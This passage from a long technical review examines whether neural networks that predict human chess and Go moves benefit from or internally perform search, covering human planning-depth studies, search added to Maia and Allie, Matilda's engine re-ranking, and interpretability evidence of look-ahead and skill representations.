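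But the researchers generated the data with the same kind of search that their model assumes, so this only shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. Oddly, the Boltzmann model was also right less often than a random guess among four directions, which would be right about 25% of the time, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

The colour game used 46,994 rounds played by people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, and a listener must identify it. Search here means reasoning about the other person. A literal speaker just describes the colour. A more careful speaker considers how a literal listener would take each description, and might call a purple "blue" if another purple is on the screen. Each extra round of reasoning counts as one more step of budget.

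Accuracy hardly differed between the models, and the Boltzmann model did slightly better when the researchers grouped the games by difficulty. The task leaves little room for improvement, because even a model of literal speech usually identifies the right colour. Judging by the inferred budgets, the weakest pairs of players looked like purely literal speakers, while stronger pairs looked like a mixture of literal and careful ones.

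For chess, the researchers trained a network to imitate human moves and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search. The comparison model varied how strongly the search favoured moves to which the network gave high probability. Without search, the network matched 42.06% of moves. A fixed search of 100 expansions raised this to 43.64%, and inferring budgets raised it to 44.17%. The inferred budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game.

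Most of the gain came from including a search. Inferring budgets instead of using a fixed search added about half a percentage point, on a test set of only 12,040 moves. The standard error of a single accuracy figure on that set is also about half a point, although testing the models on the same moves makes the comparison between them more precise.

The chess network was also small, with four blocks of layers. It learned from about six million moves, far fewer than the first Maia networks, which predicted about half of human moves on a different test. A stronger network might already make many of the predictions that search supplied here. The budgets rose steadily with skill and time, which supports early stopping better than the accuracy does, because the researchers did not build in the assumption that stronger players or longer games should involve more search.

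### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have measured planning depth more directly, mostly in games simpler than chess. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. In their model, a player repeatedly extends the most promising line of play, drops lines that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, such as three pieces in a row. They fitted the model to each person's moves and measured depth as the length of the best line it found.

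The estimates fell between four and six plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Planning depth increased as 30 people practised over five sessions, and it also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. In the laboratory, players gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less, and they attributed a small loss to slightly worse judgment of positions.

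People also planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they didn't play any better. The fitted model suggests that they overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit. So even in a study that found clear limits on depth, a large part of human error came from overlooking features within the range players searched. Models without tree search or without these oversights predicted people's moves less well.

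The figure of four to six is probably too high, since it exceeds what participants said they did and what some earlier studies found. The fitted model ends its search at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing, which people tend not to do. Adding a rule to stop once the decision was unlikely to change lowered the estimated depths, though depth still grew with expertise. For chess, *CogniPlay* (2025) summarizes older studies as finding an average depth of 4.8 to 5.3 plies among expert players rated about 2000.

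Beginners look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 9,892 moves from 302 people playing unfamiliar board games once each. The model that best predicted these moves looked one move ahead, scored the resulting positions by simple rules of thumb, and chose between them with an exponential rule like the one in the X and Y example. Its log loss per move was 0.51 lower than that of a model that searched about five plies deep.

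The deeper model also evaluated positions differently, so depth may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers varied depth separately in a related test, where people judged whether a game was fair before playing it, and the model matched people less well when it searched further ahead. Late in the game, deeper versions of the model predicted moves about as well as the shallow one. Fewer legal moves remain by then, which may make it easier to look further ahead.

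Collins and colleagues also asked 314 other people to watch recorded games and predict the next move. The one-step model matched these predictions better than the deeper model did. The observers had the same task as a text predictor, and they seem to have done it without looking much further ahead than the beginners they were watching.

Researchers can at least estimate depth and noise separately, whether or not they are separate causes of error. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* estimated both in a multi-step task and found that older adults planned about 0.3 steps less deeply than younger adults and chose more noisily.

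*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which people traced the most rewarding path through a scrolling pattern of disks. When short of time, they looked less far ahead or updated their plan less often, but kept their calculations precise. This is some evidence for early stopping over noisy choice, at least for that task.

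Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation, which gives people a good reason to stop. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N possible sequences. In a chess position with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 24 million five-ply sequences, and people explore a tiny share of them. One theory that Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss, called plan-until-habit, holds that people search to some depth and then rely on values learned from experience for whatever lies beyond. A predictor of such people would need to model their habits as well as their search.

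People also adjust how deeply they search to suit the situation. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position, they compared the moves Stockfish chose at search depths 1 and 15. Players spent more time on positions where the deeper search improved the choice, and stronger players did this more. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that needed 1 to 8 steps of planning. For each set of problems, the planner that best explained people's first attempts had just enough depth to solve the problems.

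An average depth of about five can therefore be misleading, because the same person may look one move ahead in a familiar position and calculate eight steps when a problem seems to require it. The model of Jacob and colleagues doesn't capture this variation, because it gives each group of players a single distribution of budgets that it applies to every position.

Language models that write out their reasoning show a different pattern from people. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had such models play the same four-in-a-row game and extracted every line of play that 14 of them wrote down. The deepest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model. Yet the models' moves best matched a rule that looked one move ahead and ignored the deeper lines.

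The researchers then tested three models by deleting parts of their written reasoning and letting them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs that looked one move ahead cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper ones made little difference. These models have learned to write deliberation that resembles an expert's, but they make little use of its deeper parts. This result is about written search and provides little evidence about whether a network searches within its own computation.

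### What a predictor would have to compute

If people chose as the Boltzmann model describes, predicting them well would require knowing the true value of each action. A Boltzmann player avoids a loss 20 moves away as reliably as an equally large loss on the next move, so a predictor would have to find the distant loss too, even if no human player could. Under this model, human error in the training data would not limit the search the predictor learns.

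A predictor might still gain little from working out the true values of moves, because in this model poor players hardly respond to them. With β near 0.03, as in the first chess position, even an error that loses a queen lowers the predicted chance of choosing a move only from 50% to 44%.

If people stop searching early, how much a predictor benefits from searching deeper depends on how many people search that deeply. If half of the positions where X seems to win a pawn are traps and half are safe, a predictor that searches only to the shallow depth can't tell them apart and has to give X the same probability in both. Searching further separates them, and the benefit depends on the share of players who see the trap. In the safe positions, players choose X 73% of the time.

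| Players who see the trap | X chosen in traps | Reduction in average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 44% | 0.045 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.003 |
| 2% | 72% | 0.0001 |
| 0% | 73% | 0 |

The benefit of finding the trap shrinks roughly with the square of the share of players who see it. Reducing that share from 40% to 2%, a factor of 20, reduces the benefit by a factor of more than 300. If nobody sees the trap, finding it doesn't improve the prediction at all. A predictor of players who stop searching early therefore needs to search only as far as the deepest search budget that is common enough to matter. That may include the budgets of fairly rare players, because a large training set can reward small improvements, but these improvements compete with everything else the network could learn.

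This supports the claim that the training data limits search depth, but puts the limit deeper than the typical player's search. A network trained on players of many strengths must also predict the strong ones, including in the positions where they think hardest. If the network uses an inner search that works like an anytime algorithm, predicting weaker players takes little extra computation, because their choices can come from earlier stages of the same search. The limit would then be the search depth of the best players who appear often in the data.

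The human studies suggest that real errors combine limited search with noise and oversights. Oversights don't necessarily raise the limit on how far a network learns to search. To predict that a player will sometimes miss a threat three plies ahead, the network has to find the threat and estimate how often similar players miss it, but it doesn't have to search further than the player does when they see the threat.

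Networks can learn to use evidence about a player's budget without any search program. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added the players' clock times to a network of the same design as Maia-3 and compared moves sampled from it with moves sampled from a copy without them. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with clock times blundered on 11.4% of the same positions, and the one without them on 9.5%. Giving the first network false clock times that showed plenty of time left lowered its blunder rate to 9.0%.

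The network without clock information played too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they were in a hurry, as expected if it had learned an average over both. Information about time also helped *Otter* (2026), another network that predicts human moves. It raised accuracy by 2.38 percentage points beyond what earlier moves provided, with improvements in all 11 rating brackets.

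A smaller search budget or a lower β could each explain why players blunder more when short of time, but the two models predict different extra blunders. If hurried players stop searching earlier, they should mostly miss refutations that lie several moves ahead and still see the immediate ones. If their choices only become noisier, the depth of the refutation shouldn't matter among equally serious mistakes. Sorting the extra blunders by the depth of their refutation, for both the players and the network, would help distinguish the two models.

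## What search adds to predicting and matching strong players

If people err because they stop searching early, a predictor should gain from looking ahead about as far as those people do, but no further. Researchers can test this by attaching a search program to a network that predicts human moves and measuring how much the predictions improve. The improvement should be small for weak players and larger for strong ones, and it should stop growing once the program searches deeper than the players.

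### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain. A network estimates who is winning there, and the program adds this estimate to a running average for each move along the path. After a set number of rounds, the program plays the move it explored most often, or picks a move with probability proportional to how often it explored it.

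At each position s on the way down, the program follows the move a for which this sum is largest:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q is the move's average estimate so far, τ is the probability the network gave the move before any search, and N is the number of times the program has explored it. The second term draws the program towards moves with a high τ and a low N. As a move's N grows, its Q matters more. The constant c sets how much weight τ gets.

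In AlphaZero, the prior probabilities come from a network trained on self-play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used a network trained to predict human moves instead. (Jacob also led the later work on inference budgets.) They drew on an earlier result that this kind of search approximately finds the move probabilities π that maximize

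$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is now the total number of rounds. The first term rewards good moves. The second is a penalty for departing from the human probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large c therefore keeps the search close to human play, and a small c lets it choose whatever looks best.

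In the earlier example position, 30% of players find the best move, 60% blunder and 10% play a third move. Suppose a network has learned exactly these probabilities, and search gives the three moves values of +0.2, −0.3 and 0, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The table shows how roughly 50 rounds of search would change the network's probabilities. The last two columns give the average log loss in nats for the original players and for a stronger group who choose the three moves 65%, 25% and 10% of the time.

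| Search | Best move | Blunder | Third move | Loss, original players | Loss, stronger players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| c = 10 | 37% | 52% | 11% | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| c = 2 | 64% | 27% | 9% | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| c = 0.5 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 1.88 | 1.05 |

The network already predicts the original players perfectly, so any search makes its predictions worse. For the stronger players, moderate influence from the search brings the loss almost to its lowest possible value, and more influence makes the predictions worse again. Search can therefore improve a predictor only where people choose better moves than the network predicts.

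### Search kept close to human play

Jacob and colleagues added 50 rounds of search to three of the 2020 Maia networks. The networks' own estimates of who was winning guided the search. The networks learned these estimates from the results of human games, so the search used no chess knowledge from an engine. The table shows how often the most probable move matched the move the human played.

| Players' rating | No search | Search, best c tested | Search, c = 0.5 |
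|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The improvement grew from 0.2 percentage points for the weakest players to 1.1 for the strongest. The best value of c was also lower for the strongest group, which means their moves followed the search's values more closely. Giving the search too much influence lowered accuracy at every rating, most of all for the weakest players.

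Search also helped more in slower games. For 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in games of 15 minutes with 15 extra seconds per move. For 1500-rated players, the gain rose from 0.2 points in three-minute games to 0.7 in ten-minute ones. The figures for the slowest games come from few positions, but the trend fits the idea that people calculate more when they have time.

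Each network gained even more from search when it predicted players stronger than those it had learned from, much like the network in the example above. This suggests that a player's improvement from one rating to the next resembles what a small amount of search does to a network's choices.

Search affected playing strength much more than prediction accuracy. With search and c set to 2, the Maia network for 1900-rated players scored 88% against the same network without search, a difference of about 350 rating points. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at once, a related method made a network considerably stronger without changing how accurately it predicted people.

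### Allie: more search where people think longer

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* extended this approach with Allie, the network that reads a game as a sequence of moves. Its developers started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games between people, without engine games or engine evaluations.

Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long the player will think and who will win. Its predictions of the winner were about as accurate as Stockfish's. In the middle of games between closely matched players, Allie picked the winner 65.6% of the time and Stockfish 62.9%. But Allie misjudged some positions that depended on a checkmate or a sacrifice, which are hard to evaluate without working out the moves ahead.

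Allie varies the number of search rounds in proportion to the thinking time it predicts for each position, with an average of 50 rounds. The predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people actually took. The developers also adjusted c so that a long search would stay as close to the human probabilities as a short one.

To measure playing strength, the researchers had five systems play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie sampled its moves from the probabilities it predicted for a player at the opponent's rating. A greedy version always played the move it predicted a 2500-rated player would be most likely to make, regardless of the opponent's rating. Two more versions used search, one with 50 rounds for every move and the other with the adaptive number. The fifth system was the 2020 Maia network nearest to the opponent's rating.

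The researchers converted each system's results into a performance rating, which is the rating implied by its score and its opponents' ratings. A player who scores 50% against 2500-rated opponents has a performance rating of 2500.

| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average gap from opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 2020 Maia network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
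| Allie, sampled | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, greedy | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, 50 rounds of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Sampling from a perfect predictor would have matched the opponents' strength at every rating. Without search, Allie nearly matched 1100-rated players but fell about 360 points short against 2500-rated ones. Human error in the training data can't explain that shortfall, because 2500-rated players evidently make fewer serious errors than Allie did. A single pass through this network didn't reproduce what strong players work out during a game.

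Playing the most probable move removed only about a third of the shortfall. Adaptive search removed all of it, using only predictions that Allie had learned from human games. A network trained on human games can therefore have the knowledge needed for grandmaster-level blitz but still need a program that compares lines of play to reach that level.

These performance ratings are approximate. If the games had been spread evenly, each system would have played about 190 in each of eight rating groups, giving each rating a standard error of roughly 25 to 40 points. The error is probably larger at 2500, because few players are that strong. The gap of nearly 400 points between sampling and adaptive search is far too large to be chance, but adaptive search's 210-point lead over fixed search is less certain. The opponents also knew they were playing a bot, which may have changed how they played.

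### Why rare blunders barely affect accuracy

Search barely changed how well Allie predicted people's moves. Overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above. The fixed and adaptive versions had almost the same accuracy, though their performance against 2500-rated players differed by 210 points.

Suppose a network predicts a strong player perfectly, except that in every position it gives a 2% probability to a losing blunder that the player would never make. The most probable move stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Every other move keeps 98% of the probability it should have, which raises the log loss by −log 0.98, or about 0.02 nats per move. That is about a tenth of Maia-2's improvement over the 2020 network on players rated around 1900 and above.

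But a bot that samples 40 moves per game from this network will blunder at least once in 55% of its games. If each blunder loses the game, a bot that would otherwise score 50% against its opponents scores 22%. That would lower its rating by about 220 points, even though the error doesn't change the network's accuracy and barely changes its log loss.

Comments from Allie's opponents fit this explanation. After playing the sampled version, one 2038-rated player wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". A short search often finds the reply that wins the piece, so the program explores the bad move less.

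Unlikely moves are only part of the problem. The greedy version always plays its most probable move, yet it lost 75% of its games against players above 2400. In some positions, that move must have been a blunder.

Prediction training rewards a network for removing such blunders, but the reward is small compared with the blunders' effect on game results. A network can therefore become good at predicting strong players long before it plays as well as they do. For the same reason, search that improves log loss only slightly may still make a network much stronger.

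### Engine evaluations as evidence about human moves

Allie's search depends on how well Allie judges positions. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests what much stronger calculation can add to a predictor. The system, also called Matilda, takes the 16 moves that the medium-sized Maia-3 network rates most probable. More than 99% of the time, these include the move the person played. Stockfish then searches each move to a depth of 14 and scores it.

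A small network called a re-ranker takes Maia-3's probabilities and Stockfish's scores and adjusts the probability of each move. Before training, it leaves Maia-3's predictions unchanged. Training rewards it for predicting the move the human played, so it can learn to discount Stockfish's scores in positions where people usually don't find the best move.

Carlson tested Matilda on 1.56 million moves by players rated above 2500, after excluding known engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data with the same random seed, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. A third version used scores from Leela, which searches differently. The table shows percentage reductions in log loss.

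| Players' rating | Full Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Added by Stockfish's scores | Added by Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The last two columns are better evidence about search. The small version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so the re-ranker and the extra games from strong players did little by themselves. The full system trained on much more data, including an extra stage on players above 3000, and nobody has measured how much of its 21.9% improvement comes from search. For players above 3000, adding Stockfish's scores improved prediction by 9.6%, or about 0.11 nats per move.

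Stockfish and Leela gave nearly the same results up to 3000, which suggests that the benefit comes from calculation in general, not from something specific to one engine. Above 3000, Leela helped less, probably because Carlson limited it to 800 positions per search.

The sudden rise at 2800 in the full system's results is partly an artefact of which positions Stockfish scored. It scored every position from players above 2800, but below that rating it scored only positions from rapid games, which are slower than blitz. Most of the test positions below 2800 came from blitz, so Matilda had no engine scores for them. Its small gains there don't show that search is useless for predicting players below 2800.

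The few rapid positions from players rated 2700 to 2800 did have engine scores, and on those the reduction was 6.8%. This could mean search helps well below 2800, especially when people have time to calculate. But Maia-3 learned only from blitz games, so part of the improvement may come from adjusting its predictions to slower play.

### Where engine scores help and where they hurt

To see where the improvement came from, Carlson sorted about 49,000 positions from the paired experiment by whether the player chose Stockfish's top move and by whether Maia-3's top move failed. Maia-3's move counted as a failure if Stockfish scored it at least one pawn below the best of the 16 moves.

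| Player's choice | Maia-3's favourite | Positions | Reduction in log loss from Stockfish's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's favourite | Failed | 886 | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's favourite | Sound | 23,317 | 21.4% |
| Another move | Failed | 1,673 | −3.8% |
| Another move | Sound | 23,456 | −4.2% |

Adding engine scores improved the predictions most where Maia-3's top move failed tactically and the player found Stockfish's top move. The scores made the predictions slightly worse where players chose a move other than Stockfish's. Some of those moves were mistakes, but others were probably about as good as Stockfish's top move.

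Part of this pattern follows from how the positions were sorted. Any information that raises the probability of Stockfish's top move improves the predictions where players chose that move and worsens them where they didn't. A fairer comparison groups the positions only by whether Maia-3's top move failed, since that doesn't depend on which move the player chose.

In Carlson's figures, positions where Maia-3's top move failed made up 5% of the total but accounted for about a third of the overall improvement. Engine scores helped eight or nine times as much per position there as elsewhere, so the benefit is concentrated where Maia-3 misses something tactical.

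Even these very strong players chose Stockfish's top move only about half the time. The re-ranker can't determine in advance whether a player will find that move, so raising its probability helps only if players find it often enough. When Maia-3's top move failed, players rated above 2800 avoided it 69% of the time, and those above 3000 did so 83% of the time. Stronger players are more likely to see the problem, which makes the search more useful for predicting their moves.

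Some of the benefit of engine scores at the highest ratings may come from making up for Maia-3's unreliable rating input. One training band covered everyone above 2600, so the network had little opportunity to learn how a 3000-rated player differs from a 2700-rated one. In one test position, raising the stated ratings to 3200 cut the probability of its top move from 65% to 27%, a change Carlson considers too large for the training data to justify.

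The version without engine scores is a partial check, because it learned from the same games by strong players and barely improved. But only the small re-ranker was trained, while Maia-3's weights stayed fixed. Retraining the whole network on elite games might teach it to recognize many of these moves in a single pass, leaving less for an engine to add. Carlson worked alone and trained each version only once, so the exact percentages could change in another run.

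### The same experiment in Go

Carlson repeated the paired experiment in Go, using a network that predicts human moves and a search by KataGo, a leading Go program. The prediction network takes an amateur's rank or the year of a professional's game as an input, and it learned from enough professional games to avoid Maia-3's problem with elite players.

| Players | Reduction in log loss from search |
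|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% |

Search did not measurably improve predictions of amateurs' moves, even though these players were strong amateurs, ranked 5 dan and above. For professionals, it reduced the loss by about 2%. The older professional games were played before the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, after which engine study became common. The gain in those games can't come from players memorizing engine moves, so it is better evidence that the search matched something the professionals worked out for themselves.

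Earlier experiments by Jacob and colleagues support the result for professionals. They added 50 rounds of search to a different network, which reduced its log loss on professional games from 2015 and 2016 by 2.1%, from 1.388 to 1.359 nats. The search relied entirely on what the network had learned from human games.

The result for amateurs is weaker. Carlson gave each amateur position one search of 100 rounds, which covered only about a third of the candidate moves. In the professional games, KataGo searched every candidate separately for 150 rounds. The less thorough search of amateur positions could explain some of the difference between the groups, and could have missed a small benefit in the rare positions where amateurs calculate carefully.

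### Searching deeper than the players

To see whether the benefit of search levels off with depth, Carlson had Stockfish rescore 89,692 of the chess positions at depth 21, which took about 15 times as much computation as depth 14.

| Players' rating | Reduction in log loss, depth 14 | Reduction in log loss, depth 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2800–3000 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 3000 and above | 18.0% | 19.9% |

For players between 2800 and 3000, the deeper search was almost no better than the shallower one at predicting the moves people played, adding 0.02 percentage points before rounding. Yet the two depths gave different best candidates in about a third of positions.

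For players rated above 3000, the deeper scores added almost two percentage points. This fits the idea that the strongest players see further ahead, but the group contributed only 6,426 positions. The re-ranker had also trained only on depth-14 scores, and might have made better use of the deeper ones if it had been retrained on them.

This experiment can't show where the benefit levels off. A depth of 14 is already far beyond the five or so plies that expert chess players average in studies, although strong players can calculate much further in a forced line. Comparing depths of 2, 4, 8 and 14 would show how quickly the benefit levels off, and repeating this in every rating band would show whether it does so at a greater depth for stronger players.

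### How much search prediction training rewards

In chess, search improved predictions more for stronger players in every set of experiments. The search used by Jacob and colleagues reduced log loss by 0.7% for players rated 1500 and by 1.5% for those rated 1900. In the paired experiment with Matilda, the reduction rose from 2.3% at a rating of 2800 to 9.6% at 3000 and above. These numbers come from different networks and searches, so they don't form a single curve.

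This supports, in one respect, the claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns. If adding a search program hardly improves a network's predictions, training offers little reward for learning that extra search. Search improves predictions of weak players' moves only slightly, and for players rated just below 3000, searching much deeper adds hardly any further improvement. The reward for search shrinks as the players in the training data see less, though human error doesn't set a single fixed depth at which it disappears.

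In a record of games by players of mixed strength, the strongest players' games still provide some reward for deeper search, but everyone else's games dilute it. If search reduced the loss by 5% in the highest of Maia-3's 22 rating bands and did nothing in the others, the average loss would fall by only about 0.2%, a small reward for the resources needed to build a deeper search.

A search program outside the network can only add what the network hasn't already worked out. The small benefit for weak players could mean that predicting their moves takes little search, or that the network already does that search internally. Maia-3 gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Monroe and colleagues found that it predicted human moves better without a search program than Allie did with one, and that its lead grew with the players' rating. Calculation should matter most for the strongest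 players. But Maia-3 also differs from Allie in its design and training games, so it may have learned to recognize more good moves without search, or it may be comparing lines of play within its eight layers.

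## What has been found inside networks trained on engine play and on human games

To find out whether a search-free network compares lines of play within a single pass, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between receiving the position and choosing a move. The best evidence of looking ahead comes from a network trained on an engine's searches. Studies of networks trained on human games have mostly focused on other questions, such as how the networks represent the board and the players' skill.

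### Look-ahead in a network trained on an engine's searches

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network from Leela Chess Zero without its search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and like Maia-3 it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned from the results of Monte Carlo tree search by an earlier Leela network. It has a Lichess rating above 2600 when choosing each move in a single pass.

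The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. Each solution starts with a winning move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the follow-up.

Activation patching tests for this kind of dependence. The researchers run the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece removed. They then run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. If this lowers the probability of the winning move from p to p′, the size of the effect is the drop in log odds:

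$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

A large drop means the network's choice depended on information in the activations the researchers replaced. To avoid picking up simple pattern recognition, they chose alterations that strongly affected this network's output but barely affected the weaker network's.

At layer 10, replacing the activations for the follow-up's destination square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares, which exclude the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

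Attention heads carry information between a transformer's tokens, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the follow-up's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves, such as a knight's. In longer puzzles, the researchers took the heads matching the piece that would make the follow-up move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests that the network also uses information about what the follow-up would achieve.

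The researchers also used probing, which means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from a network's activations. Their probe tried to find the follow-up's destination by giving each square y a probability

$$P(y) \propto \exp\left(h_y^{\top} M\, h_1\right)$$

where h_y is the vector of activations for square y, h₁ is the vector for the first move's destination, and M is a matrix learned from examples. The probe found the right square 92% of the time. On a copy of the network with random parameters it managed only 15%, so it could not have worked out the answer from the board layout by itself. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, while patching shows that the output depends on it.

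This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but in an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the first move sacrifices a piece. The figure was 47% before the researchers filtered the puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares plans, which inner search requires.

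### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies. In most kinds of five-ply puzzle, patching the fifth ply's destination square affected the choice of the first move. Probes identified the seventh ply's destination square with low accuracy, though more often than on a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from these later moves, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances.

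Cruz also looked for signs that the network evaluates more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each move a probability of around one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, and it is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing inner search. But Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

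### Solutions that don't reach the output

A network can also work out a winning move and then choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same Leela network with the logit lens, which passes activations from a middle layer straight to the output stage to show what move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. When the network always played its most probable move, its tournament rating was 1082 if read after layer 10 and 2268 if read after the last layer.

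In some puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The destination square of the follow-up move still had an outsized effect, and probes could still identify that move in up to 79% of cases. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

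The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before the shift and failed 129 that it had solved.

These mistakes do not match the training target. The researchers ran the training search procedure on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The preference for safe play probably helps in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong.

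The same sort of override could be useful in a network that predicts human moves, because it would let the network find a sacrifice and still give it a low probability when predicting players who usually miss it.

### Skill as something a network represents

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, only to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games from Lichess. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

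Probes on the 16-layer model identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a model with random parameters. To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen subtracted the direction representing a particular piece from its activations. If the model no longer represents the piece, its moves should be legal on a board without it. They were legal 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the subtraction.

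Other probes classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. Their accuracy was 90.5% on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on one with random weights.

Karvonen then changed the skill representation directly. Subtracting the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games gave a vector v. During play, each chosen layer's activations x became

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

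where a positive α pushes towards stronger play and a negative α towards weaker play. The table shows each model's score over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, rated around 1300, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
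| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Lowering the 16-layer model's skill reduced its rating by about 490 points in games from the normal start, by the usual rating formula. Raising its skill added only about 20 points in those games, but about 230 in games that opened with random moves. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like the work of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves afterward. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the randomly opened games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

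The same parameters can therefore produce both weak and stronger play, and an internal estimate of skill helps select between them. But the small gain from the normal starting position is no sign of hidden ability far above the model's usual play. The experiment also doesn't show whether the stronger moves come from looking ahead or from better heuristics.

In a variant of their retraining experiment on Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues trained the final layer only on activations computed at the highest stated rating, then applied it to activations computed at the lowest ratings. The share of best moves in the lowest band still rose to 80.0%, almost as high as when they trained on activations from every rating. Maia-2 must therefore encode the relevant information in much the same way at the lowest and highest ratings.

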